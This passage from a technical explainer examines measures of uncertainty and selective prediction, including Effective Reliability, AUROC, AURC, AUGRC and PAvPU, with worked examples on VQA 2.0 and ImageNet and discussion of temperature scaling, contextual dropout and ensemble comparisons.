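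Effective Reliability is noisy at high costs for the same reason that C@R is noisy at low risks. At a cost of 100, one wrong answer among 106,338 questions lowers the score by almost 0.1 percentage points. When Whitehead and colleagues stopped penalizing answers that they judged acceptable, one CLIP-ViL model's score rose from 8.7% to 9.3%, a difference of about six questions. Wieczorek and colleagues found the score stable only up to a cost of about 100.

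The best questions to answer can also differ between the two measures. Suppose one answer is certain to score 0.3, while another has a 95% chance of scoring 1 and a 5% chance of scoring 0. The second has a much lower expected error (0.05 against 0.7), so a selector designed for C@R should rank it first. But at a cost of 100 for a wrong answer, the first adds 0.3 to Effective Reliability, while the second adds an expected 0.95 − 5 = −4.05.

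### The best possible selector

In the table of ten answers, declining only the two that scored 0 gave 0.68 at every cost, the same as the model's accuracy. Whitehead and colleagues proved that this always happens. If a model declines exactly when its answer would have an accuracy of 0, there are two cases:

- The accuracy is above 0. The model answers, and the question scores its accuracy.
- The accuracy is 0. The model declines, and the question scores 0, which is also its accuracy.

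Each question's score therefore equals its VQA accuracy, and the average score equals the average VQA accuracy. No selector can score higher with the same answers, because withholding a partly or fully correct answer scores 0 and giving a wrong one scores −c.

For C@R, the best possible selector ranks the answers by their true accuracy. If every answer were either right or wrong, a model with 70% accuracy could reach a C@1% of 70%/0.99 ≈ 70.7% with this selector. This is slightly higher than its accuracy because up to 1% of the answers it gives can be wrong.

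Partial credit lowers this maximum. Five of the ten answers have full marks, and adding the one that scored 0.9 would raise the risk to 0.1/6 = 1.7%, which is above the 1% limit. The best possible C@1% is therefore 50%, although the accuracy is 68%. The other 18 points of accuracy come from partly correct answers. CLIP-ViL has an accuracy of 70.0%, and its best possible C@1% is 65.7%.

The best selector for Effective Reliability answers more questions, because declining a partly correct answer would not improve the score. With CLIP-ViL, it would answer 77.7% of the questions at a risk of 9.9%, even if the penalty for a wrong answer were 100.

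CLIP-ViL's C@1% with MaxProb is about 59 points below the best possible value, and trained selectors close only a small part of the gap. No real selector could close it completely, because reaching the best possible value requires knowing the human answers, and whether three or four of ten annotators wrote "white" is partly chance.

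## Ranking scores for models of unequal accuracy

*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes two hypothetical models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. An investor can avoid acting on any of Model B's wrong predictions by ignoring those with confidence below 0.6.

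| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Coverage at 1% risk | 0% | 40% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Model B is underconfident by 0.4 when it is right and overconfident by 0.4 when it is wrong, so its ECE is 0.4. AURC is the average risk over all coverages. Model A's risk is 5% at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.05. Model B's risk is zero up to 40% coverage and then climbs to 60% at full coverage, which gives an AURC of 0.23. Galil and colleagues give 0.12 for Model B, which doesn't match the usual definition, but Model A's AURC is lower either way. Model A also has the better negative log-likelihood and Brier score.

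Only the last two rows favor Model B. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A's answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random scores. Model B's AUROC is 1 because every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold falls.

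Which model is more useful depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. Model A then averages 0.95 − 0.05c points per question, and Model B averages 0.40 if it declines whenever its confidence is 0.4. The two are equal at c = 11, so Model B is better only if c is greater than 11. If the models must answer every question, Model A is clearly better.

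Model B's calibration is also easy to repair. Anyone with some labeled examples could replace 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which would reduce its ECE to zero. Replacing scores this way would not help Model A, because its scores are all the same.

AUROC needs adapting for VQA 2.0 because answers can earn partial credit. Galil and colleagues define ranking quality more generally, as the probability that, of two answers with different errors, the one with the smaller error has the higher confidence. The ten VQA answers that illustrated the risk-coverage curve scored 1, 1, 0.9, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, from most to least confident. They form 45 pairs, of which 11 have equal scores. Of the other 34 pairs, 28 are in the right order, which gives a ranking quality of 0.82.

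### The dispute over comparing AUROCs

Psychologists use a rescaled version of AUROC to study how well people judge their own answers. According to Galil and colleagues, people typically reach 0.60 to 0.75, while the 523 ImageNet classifiers in their survey reached 0.77 to 0.88. They call this comparison somewhat unfair, partly because the tasks differ. Ashukha and colleagues go further and argue that AUROCs are not comparable even between two classifiers tested on the same images. Their argument has four steps:

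1. Detecting errors is a classification task of its own, in which each answer has the label "right" or "wrong".
2. These labels depend on the model, because each model makes its own errors.
3. Two models therefore face two different error-detection tasks.
4. Scores on different tasks are not comparable.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third fails when two methods give the same answers, such as when a researcher adds a trained selector to a frozen network. AUROC then compares two rankings of the same right and wrong answers. Ashukha and colleagues also accept AUROC for detecting images from outside the training data, because the model doesn't affect which images those are.

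Galil and colleagues reject the fourth step. They object to AURC because it depends on accuracy as well as ranking. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the model's accuracy. They argue that AUROC and coverage at a fixed accuracy can therefore "normalize" differences in accuracy. As evidence, they report that the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy across their classifiers was only 0.03.

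That correlation shows that more accurate classifiers did not generally have higher AUROCs, but not how AUROC changes when one model becomes more accurate, which is what matters for judging a new training method.

### A model that fixes only its easy errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Of its 30 wrong answers, 20 have low confidence, which makes them easy to detect, and 10 have high confidence. Better training then corrects the 20 low-confidence errors and raises the confidence of those answers to 0.70, but changes nothing else.

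| Confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 right | 40 right |
| 0.80 | 10 wrong | 10 wrong |
| 0.70 | 30 right | 50 right |
| 0.30 | 20 wrong | none |

Before the change, the 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in 1,800 of them, so AUROC is 0.86. Afterward, the 90 right and 10 wrong answers form 90 × 10 = 900 pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in only 400 of them, so AUROC falls to 0.44. The model is now more accurate and no worse on any question, yet by this measure its confidence separates right from wrong answers less well than random scores would.

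The overall AUROC fell because the easily detected errors disappeared. The lower score describes the new model correctly, since its remaining errors are hard to detect, but it doesn't show that training damaged the confidence scores. On the 80 questions that didn't change, AUROC is 0.57 both before and after training.

AUROC would still fall, from 0.86 to 0.67, if the corrected answers' confidence rose to 0.95 rather than to a middling value. Yet the model could then answer 60 questions without an error, up from 40.

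Yukun Ding and colleagues raised the same problem by making a classifier less accurate. They changed its least confident right answers to wrong ones, left all the confidences as they were, and found that AUROC rose. Galil and colleagues reply that if an answer changed, its confidence would probably change too. They also argue that the rise can reflect a real improvement, because enough such changes produce a model whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, like Model B's.

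The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a model can reach a perfect AUROC without offering its users anything new. In the example, changing the 30 right answers at 0.70 confidence to wrong ones lowers accuracy from 70% to 40% but raises AUROC from 0.86 to 1. Someone who accepts only answers with a confidence of 0.95 then gets 40 right answers and no wrong ones. The original model gave the same 40 answers at that threshold, and users willing to accept some errors could lower the threshold to get more right answers.

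Coverage at a fixed risk handles these cases better, but it measures what a user gets from the whole system, so it depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as its ranking. Correcting the model's easy errors leaves its coverage at 1% risk at 40% but raises its coverage at 10% risk from 40% to 100%. Even with the best possible selector, coverage at 1% risk can't exceed about 40% for Model B, compared with about 96% for Model A.

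Ashukha and colleagues are therefore right that AUROC can't show which of two models with different errors has the better method for estimating uncertainty. But their conclusion is too strong if the aim is only to describe how well each model's confidence separates its own right and wrong answers. Someone choosing between Model A and Model B would want to know how accurate they are, and that one has an AUROC of 0.5 and the other 1.

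### Excess AURC

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, tried to correct AURC for accuracy by subtracting the lowest value that the model could reach with the same answers. A perfect ranking puts all the right answers first. With an error rate of e, the risk is zero up to a coverage of 1 − e and then rises to e as the model gives its wrong answers. The area under this curve is approximately

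best AURC = e + (1 − e) × log(1 − e)

where the logarithm is natural. One of their classifiers had an error rate of 29% on CIFAR-100, which gives a best AURC of 0.048. Excess AURC is the actual AURC minus this value, so a perfect ranking always has an excess of zero.

The correction works for perfect rankings but not for poor ones. Galil and colleagues compare two models, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%. Each gives all its answers the same confidence, so neither can rank them. Their AURCs equal their error rates, 0.80 and 0.20, and the best possible values at those accuracies are about 0.48 and 0.02. The excess is therefore 0.32 for the less accurate model and 0.18 for the more accurate one. Model A from the share-price example has an excess of only 0.05, although its confidence is also useless for ranking.

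*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) uses a normalized AURC, which divides the excess AURC by that of a random ranking. Random rankings then score 1 and perfect rankings 0 at any accuracy, but the values in between still depend on which errors a model makes. For a large test set with the proportions in the table above, fixing the easy errors lowers AURC from 0.102 to 0.080 but raises excess AURC from 0.051 to 0.075 and normalized AURC from 0.21 to 0.79. Both corrected measures make the improved model look worse, as AUROC does.

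### The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve

Traub and colleagues attribute part of the problem with excess AURC to the heavy weight AURC gives to confident errors. They propose an alternative, the generalized risk, which divides the number of wrong answers given by the total number of questions asked. Its average over all coverages is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), and lower is better.

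If answers are either right or wrong and no confidences tie, this area depends only on the error rate e and AUROC. Averaging over all coverages is the same as setting the threshold at the confidence of one randomly chosen answer, X. The area is then the probability that a second random answer, Y, is wrong and has higher confidence than X. There are three cases:

- Y is right. This adds nothing to the area.
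- Y is wrong and X is right, which has probability e(1 − e). Y has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Both are wrong, which has probability e². Y has the higher confidence half the time.

Adding these up gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derive by integration:

AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC) + e²/2

A random ranking has an area of e/2, and a perfect one has an area of e²/2. The area always falls if either accuracy or AUROC rises while the other stays the same. AURC lacks this property. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a classifier trained with an option to decline against Monte Carlo dropout. The first was more accurate and ranked its answers better, but dropout had the better AURC. AURC heavily penalized the first classifier for just four of its 446 errors, which were among its most confident 27% of answers. The images that produced such errors were often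 ambiguous or mislabeled.

The formula also shows how much accuracy can improve the score. A classifier with 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, the median in the survey by Galil and colleagues, has an area of 0.059. Raising its accuracy to 77% at the same AUROC lowers the area to 0.053. Achieving the same reduction through ranking alone would require raising the AUROC by more than three points, to about 0.88.

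For the model that fixed its easy errors, the area falls from 0.075 to 0.055, so this measure reflects the improvement. The accuracy term, e²/2, falls from 0.045 to 0.005, while the ranking term rises from 0.030 to 0.050. Correcting the easy errors caused both changes, so they are not separate effects of training. For right-or-wrong answers, the area adds no information to a report that already gives accuracy and AUROC, and only determines how much weight each one gets.

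That weighting doesn't suit everyone. Model A's area is 0.025 and Model B's is 0.18, but an investor who can't accept a 5% error rate should still choose Model B.

On VQA 2.0, the area can be computed directly from graded errors, although the formula with AUROC no longer applies. For the ten VQA answers, taking the total error of the answers given at each step, dividing it by ten, and averaging over the steps gives 0.094. Their AURC was 0.117.

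### When temperature scaling changes the ranking

All these measures depend on the order of the confidences, which temperature scaling can change, as an earlier example with three classes showed. To see why, write the softmax confidence in terms of how far each other class's logit lies below the highest one:

confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−gap_1 / T) + exp(−gap_2 / T) + …]

With two classes there is only one gap, and with separate sigmoids only one logit, so the order stays the same. With more classes, two images can have different patterns of gaps, and the effect can be large. Suppose a classifier has 11 classes:

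| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9 and nine of −10 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| 2 and ten of 0 | 0.425 | 0.845 |

For the first image, one competing class is nearly as probable as the top class and has about half the probability at either temperature. For the second, ten competing classes each have a small probability. Lowering the temperature reduces these small probabilities to almost zero, so the second image moves above the first in the ranking.

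The order depends only on the gap between the top two logits at very low temperatures, and on how far the top logit lies above the average logit at very high temperatures. It can change more than once between these extremes. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example of three images that are ordered differently at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that the effect is small. Their better evidence is an experiment on CIFAR-100, in which temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of three networks but hardly changed how far their rankings fell short of the ideal. They also argue that two images swap places only where their confidence curves cross, which happens at isolated temperatures if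 at all. This argument is weaker because a crossing anywhere between the old and new temperatures is enough to swap two images. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images also form more than a billion pairs, so even rare swaps could be numerous.

Galil and colleagues found larger effects on ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted a temperature on 5,000 validation images and tested it on the other 45,000. AUROC usually improved, and the worst classifiers closed most of their gap to the mediocre ones. AUROC tended to rise for classifiers with a fitted temperature below 1 and fall for those with a temperature above 1. Low temperatures give the gap between the top two logits more influence than the top logit's distance from the average, so this pattern would make sense if that gap is the better sign of an error. The size of the effect probably depends on how badly scaled a network's original logits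 were, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

Recalibration methods that work on the confidence instead of the logits can also affect the ranking, so a lower ECE can come with a worse ranking. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every confidence in a bin with the same value. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* found that this lowers AUROC, because a method with perhaps ten distinct values can't rank the answers within each bin.

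*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that a researcher could make a method based on softmax confidence look better or worse than other methods just by choosing the scale of its logits. One remedy is to tune each method's confidence score on held-out data before comparing the methods, much as Ashukha and colleagues do for log-likelihood.

Cattelan and Silva tested this remedy on 84 ImageNet classifiers. For each image, the method they recommend subtracts the average logit, divides by a measure of the overall size of that image's logits, and takes the largest result as the confidence. The divisor therefore varies from image to image, unlike a single temperature. The answers stay the same, but their ranking can change a lot. One classifier, EfficientNet-V2-XL, originally had an error rate of at least 5%, however few images it answered. After tuning, it could answer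 55.3% of the images with a 2% error rate.

After Cattelan and Silva tuned all 84 classifiers in this way, selective performance depended almost entirely on accuracy. Much of the apparent difference in how well the networks' confidence scores separated correct predictions from errors had come from the formula that converts logits into those scores. Even at equal accuracy, a method may therefore beat an untuned baseline on AURC or AUROC because the baseline is poorly scaled.

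## Counting certain and uncertain answers: PAvPU and contextual dropout

PAvPU, short for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty", requires deciding which answers count as certain, whereas ranking measures only compare confidences. Mukhoti and Gal (2018) proposed it in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* for networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and scored small square patches of pixels. In image classification and VQA, each answer is scored in place of a patch.

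Every answer falls into one of four groups. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 10 |
| Inaccurate | 12 | 18 |

PAvPU is the share of answers that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain:

PAvPU = (n_ac + n_iu) / (n_ac + n_au + n_ic + n_iu)

Here it is (60 + 18)/100 = 78%.

### What a model scores by being certain of everything

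PAvPU can be rewritten as

PAvPU = A × r + (1 − A) × w

where A is the accuracy, r is the share of right answers called certain, and w is the share of wrong answers called uncertain. In the example, A is 0.70, r is 0.86 and w is 0.60.

A model that is certain of everything has r = 1 and w = 0, so its PAvPU equals its accuracy. Mukhoti and Gal point this out and advise using PAvPU alongside a measure of accuracy.

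PAvPU minus accuracy equals the share of answers that are wrong and uncertain minus the share that are right and uncertain, or 18 − 10 = 8 points in the example. Marking answers as uncertain therefore raises the score only if most of them are wrong, which is a demanding condition for an accurate model. If a model with 95% accuracy marks 10 of its 100 answers as uncertain, including four of its five errors, its PAvPU is 93%. That is lower than the 95% it would score if it marked every answer as certain.

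When every answer is either right or wrong, this difference equals the gain in Effective Reliability from declining to answer the uncertain questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. PAvPU therefore suits a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, but not a user who needs an error rate below 1%.

In the original experiments, the network with Monte Carlo dropout marked 90% of the inaccurate patches as uncertain and had a PAvPU of 0.79. The published figures imply that about 91% of the patches were accurate, so marking every patch as certain would have given a higher score of 0.91.

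Mukhoti and Gal assumed that a model should be accurate when it is confident, but may or may not be accurate when it is uncertain. Under this assumption, a correct but uncertain answer isn't a fault, yet PAvPU counts it as one. *We Know Where We Don't Know* (2019) objects to this penalty because a model can give the right answer for an input that is unlike its training data.

PAvPU also gives credit when certainty and correctness match by chance. If a model gets 90% of answers right and labels a random 90% of all its answers certain, its expected PAvPU is 0.82. *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Ma, Rai and colleagues, 2024) found this problem at the edges of objects, where two networks had a PAvPU of about 0.85 although their certainty was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

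### The significance test for certainty

Most researchers call an answer uncertain when the entropy of its class probabilities is above a threshold. For image classification, *Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) suggests the average entropy. Fan and colleagues object that it is often unclear how much entropy should count as uncertain. They use a significance test instead:

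1. Run the network N times with random dropout and average the probabilities.
2. Take the two classes with the highest averages.
3. In each run, subtract the second class's probability from the first's.
4. Compute t = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √N).
5. Convert t into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two classes really had equal average probabilities. If it is below 0.05, call the answer certain.

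This version is for softmax outputs. VQA models with sigmoid outputs use a test that treats the two answers' probabilities as independent samples. But each run produces both probabilities with the same random dropout, so they can be correlated, which can make the test too strict or too lenient.

The verdict also depends on how many samples the researcher draws. Suppose the two leading classes have average probabilities of 0.41 and 0.39, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs:

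| Samples | t | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.38 | uncertain |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.048 | certain |
| 1,000 | 6.32 | below 0.001 | certain |

The model is the same in every row. More samples make the estimate of the average difference more precise, so with enough of them almost any answer counts as certain, and PAvPU approaches the accuracy. The test shows whether there are enough samples to tell which class has the higher average probability, not whether the answer is likely to be right. For example, a network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 with hardly any variation is "certain" after a few runs, although its answer may be wrong about half the time.

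PAvPU values based on this test are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of samples and the same p-value threshold. Fan and colleagues used 20 samples for their tests on handwritten digits, but don't state the number for ImageNet or VQA 2.0. They found broadly the same ranking of methods at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, although the scores can change a lot. On CIFAR-100, ordinary dropout had a PAvPU of 56.9% at a threshold of 0.01 and 64.1% at 0.1. Its accuracy was 79.0%, so its PAvPU would also have been 79.0% if it had been certain of every answer.

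### How contextual dropout works

Ordinary dropout switches off units at a fixed rate. Gaussian dropout multiplies them by random numbers that average 1. Concrete dropout learns the rate during training but applies the same rate to every input, whereas in contextual dropout the rate depends on the input.

Each layer of an image classifier produces many channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different visual features. Contextual dropout averages each channel over the whole image and passes the averages through two small extra layers, which produce one number per channel. In the Bernoulli version, a sigmoid turns this number into the probability of keeping the channel, and the method randomly keeps or drops the whole channel. In the Gaussian version, the number sets the variance of a random multiplier. The attention layers of a VQA model, which combine information from words and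 image regions, have several parallel parts called heads, and each head gets one dropout rate.

The training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalizes dropout distributions that are far from a prior shared by all inputs. On handwritten digits, the images that the network misclassified often had higher dropout rates. The extra layers reuse features that the network already computes, so they add few weights and little training time. On ResNet-18, a small image classifier, they increased the number of weights from 11.70 million to 11.88 million, and a training step took 1.64 seconds, compared with 1.50 seconds for Gaussian dropout.

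### Results on ImageNet and VQA 2.0

For ImageNet, Fan and colleagues added contextual dropout to a trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it for one pass through the training data. They also trained a version from scratch. For VQA 2.0, they used MCAN, a transformer with 62 dropout layers, and tested it on the validation questions. They report accuracy and PAvPU but not the difference between them, which the last column adds:

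| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy (%) | PAvPU (%) | PAvPU minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gaussian dropout | 69.46 | 72.86 | 3.40 |
| ImageNet | Contextual, fine-tuned | 70.03 | 74.68 | 4.65 |
| ImageNet | Contextual, from scratch | 70.29 | 76.47 | 6.18 |
| VQA 2.0 | Monte Carlo dropout | 66.95 | 70.04 | 3.09 |
| VQA 2.0 | Gaussian dropout | 66.96 | 70.77 | 3.81 |
| VQA 2.0 | Concrete dropout | 66.82 | 71.02 | 4.20 |
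| VQA 2.0 | Contextual, Bernoulli | 67.42 | 71.65 | 4.23 |
| VQA 2.0 | Contextual, Gaussian | 67.35 | 71.62 | 4.27 |

On ImageNet, fine-tuned contextual dropout scores 1.82 points higher on PAvPU than Gaussian dropout. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.57 points, and better sorting of predictions into certain and uncertain accounts for the other 1.25. On VQA 2.0, Bernoulli contextual dropout leads concrete dropout by 0.63 points, but 0.60 of these come from accuracy, and the remaining 0.03 is smaller than the 0.06 error margin reported for its PAvPU. Its lead over Monte Carlo dropout is better supported, since 1.14 points remain after subtracting the difference in accuracy.

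The pattern does not hold on CIFAR-100, where Gaussian dropout has the largest difference, 1.42 points compared with 0.71 and 0.76 for the two contextual versions. Both contextual versions are still more than four points more accurate. Subtracting accuracy is also only a rough way to control for it, because a more accurate method has fewer errors to mark as uncertain.

The VQA figures depend on how the researchers counted partly correct answers. According to the paper's appendix, they split each answer between the accurate and inaccurate counts. An answer with a VQA accuracy of 0.6 that the model is certain of adds 0.6 to "accurate and certain" and 0.4 to "inaccurate and certain". Applied to the ten VQA answers from the risk-coverage example, with the five most confident called certain, this gives

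| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Inaccurate | 0.1 | 3.1 |

PAvPU is 80% and accuracy is 68%, and the difference is still (3.1 − 1.9)/10, or 12 percentage points. But PAvPU cannot reach 100% here, because an answer worth 0.6 contributes at most 0.6, whether the model is certain or uncertain about it.

*Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, used the same test and the same way of counting on MCAN. Making the attention weights random raised PAvPU from 70.04% to 71.21%, while accuracy rose only from 66.95% to 67.02%, so nearly all of the gain came from better sorting. The results for the standard model also differ by type of question:

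| Question type | Accuracy (%) | PAvPU (%) | PAvPU minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 84.55 | 83.02 | −1.53 |
| Number | 48.92 | 56.81 | 7.89 |
| Other | 58.33 | 63.66 | 5.33 |

On yes/no questions, the model would have scored higher if all its answers had been counted as certain. Its overall difference is positive because of the harder questions, where uncertain answers are more often wrong.

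### Training losses built on the four counts

Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, turned the same ratio, which they call AvU, into a training loss called AvUC:

loss = −log(AvU) = log[1 + (n_au + n_ic) / (n_ac + n_iu)]

They add this to the ordinary training loss and set the entropy threshold halfway between the average entropies of right and wrong answers, measured early in training.

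Gradient descent can't work with whole-number counts, because a small change in the weights usually leaves them unchanged. Each answer therefore adds a fraction to its group, which depends on its confidence p and entropy u:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | p × (1 − tanh u) | p × tanh u |
| Inaccurate | (1 − p) × (1 − tanh u) | (1 − p) × tanh u |

The function tanh squeezes the entropy into the range from 0 to 1. Among confident errors, these weights count the most confident ones least, although they are the worst. If all the remaining probability is on one other class, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 adds about 0.11 to the "inaccurate and certain" count, but one with a confidence of 0.99 adds only about 0.01. Only the ordinary loss penalizes the most confident errors heavily.

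Krishnan and Tickoo trained a variational ResNet-50 on ImageNet with this method and tested it on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths. Under strong corruption, it had a lower ECE than the other methods they compared, and accuracy similar to a deep ensemble's. They also used the loss to choose a temperature for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, this cut ECE from 4.6% to 2.1% on clean images and from 31.5% to 27.7% at the strongest corruption, without changing any answers.

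Other researchers have reused and modified the loss. *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) adds it to the training of heart-image classifiers. *ESD* (2023) describes a softened version that still requires choosing an entropy threshold, and a second setting for how soft the counts are.

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, argue that sorting answers into groups ignores how far each one is from where it should be. On chest X-rays, AvUC raised AvU from 0.43 to 0.59 but lowered accuracy from 95% to 84%. With their own loss, which penalizes each answer by its distance from a target, the network reached 97% accuracy and an AvU of 0.90. The same network would have a higher AvU, 0.97, if it were certain of every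 answer. But its uncertainty became more informative, as the gap in average entropy between wrong and right answers grew from 0.26 to 0.45.

### PAvPU in 2026

Researchers still use PAvPU, often for tasks other than classifying whole images. In 2026, *Bayesian Neighborhood Adaptation for Graph Neural Networks* applied it to networks that process graphs, and *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* applied it to the reconstruction of 3D scenes. The second paper says that accurate but uncertain points should not lower a score, although they do lower PAvPU.

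*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) also reports AUROC, because PAvPU is sensitive to the threshold. On some unfamiliar data sets, its model was uncertain about most pixels and had a low PAvPU even where its predictions were accurate. AUROC stayed above 0.7 there, so the model's uncertainty still helped to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

*Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026), a study of laser scans, uses PAvPU as one of its two main measures but compares values only within a data set. The uncertainty threshold limits how well an accurate model can score. If half of all patches must count as uncertain and 95% are accurate, at least 45% are both accurate and uncertain, so PAvPU can't exceed 55%.

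## What the ImageNet comparisons found

Fan and colleagues tested contextual dropout on one small ImageNet classifier. Five studies published between 2019 and 2024 cover many more methods and networks. Three mainly compare methods for estimating uncertainty on one network design, ResNet-50. The other two compare networks that differ in design and training. In both kinds of comparison, the predicted classes usually change along with the confidences.

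### How many networks an averaging method is worth

It is hard to tell whether an improvement of 0.02 in negative log-likelihood (NLL) is large, so Ashukha and colleagues convert such improvements into a number of networks. A method's deep ensemble equivalent is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that matches or beats its NLL when both use their best temperature. For ImageNet, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks separately, measured ensembles of different sizes and interpolated between whole-number sizes.

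They then let each method average 50 sets of weights:

| Method | Where the 50 sets of weights come from | Accuracy | NLL | Equivalent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 50 separate training runs | 79.4% | 0.788 | 50 |
| Snapshot ensemble | one long run that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, saved after each cycle | 78.5% | 0.830 | 4.2 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | short extra cycles after normal training | 76.7% | 0.904 | 1.5 |
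| Variational inference | a learned normal distribution over weights | 76.3% | 0.920 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | a normal distribution fitted around one trained network | 76.1% | 0.934 | 1.0 |

A single network had an accuracy of 76.1% and an NLL of 0.938, so the last two methods gained almost nothing from 50 forward passes. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to the methods sampling only variations of one solution, whereas separately trained networks reach different solutions. Such variations tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging them corrects little.

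Most of the benefit of an ensemble comes from the first few networks. Going from one network to five lowers the NLL by 0.112, but going from five to 50 lowers it by only another 0.035. The snapshot ensemble, which is equivalent to 4.2 separate networks, therefore gets about 70% of the improvement that 50 give. It might do better with other settings, since Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the ones they used were poorly suited to ImageNet.

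The score also gives little information about uncertainty separate from accuracy. The methods in the table rank in the same order by accuracy and by ensemble equivalent, as one would expect from a score based on log-likelihood.

Averaging predictions over random crops of an image improved results more than sampling weights around one solution. A single network averaged over 50 random crops had an NLL of 0.805 after temperature scaling, the same as an ensemble of ten separate networks using only the central crop. Variational inference with random crops also reached 0.805, so sampling the weights gave no further improvement.

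Variational learning has improved since 2020, but when Shen and colleagues used the IVON optimizer, most of the gain in accuracy came from training rather than from averaging samples.

### Eighteen methods on one network

Galil and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet, which Ashukha and colleagues did not. On 11 networks from the older MobileNet and VGG families, they found that 30 dropout passes lowered AUROC by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Accuracy changed by at most 0.22 points, so changes in the networks' answers probably explain little of the drop. But they ranked the ordinary networks' answers by highest probability and the dropout networks' answers by entropy, so some of the drop may come from that difference.

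In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reduced this problem by trying up to fourteen ways of turning each method's predictions into a score and using the best one. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, trained it for 50 more passes through ImageNet with each of 18 methods, and repeated the training with the best settings using five random seeds.

Most methods came within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC, and newer methods did no better than deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. Two evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, had a clearly higher AUROC, but they were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. Both fell behind on average accuracy over all coverages, which increases with correct answers as well as good ranking.

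Temperature scaling and a Laplace approximation of the last layer were the best methods for calibration. Both use held-out labels to adjust the confidences. They greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE), but their AUROC was no better than the ordinary network's.

### Are more accurate networks worse calibrated?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks were poorly calibrated and that calibration could get worse as accuracy improved. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues checked whether this was a general trend, using 180 networks from 16 families.

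Researchers found that three of the most accurate model families were also well calibrated: the vision transformer (ViT), MLP-Mixer and BiT. ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but has a simpler structure. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters in a ResNet. BiT is a family of ResNets pretrained on large image collections. After temperature scaling, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT networks of the same accuracy.

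The older finding partly held within families of networks. Larger networks were more accurate but usually had a slightly higher ECE. The exception was a family trained on billions of social media images with hashtags as labels, in which larger networks were more accurate and had a lower ECE.

The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a small version had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively, and a larger version had 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36%. Since neither size nor pretraining fully explained the differences between model families, the researchers suggested that architecture plays a major part.

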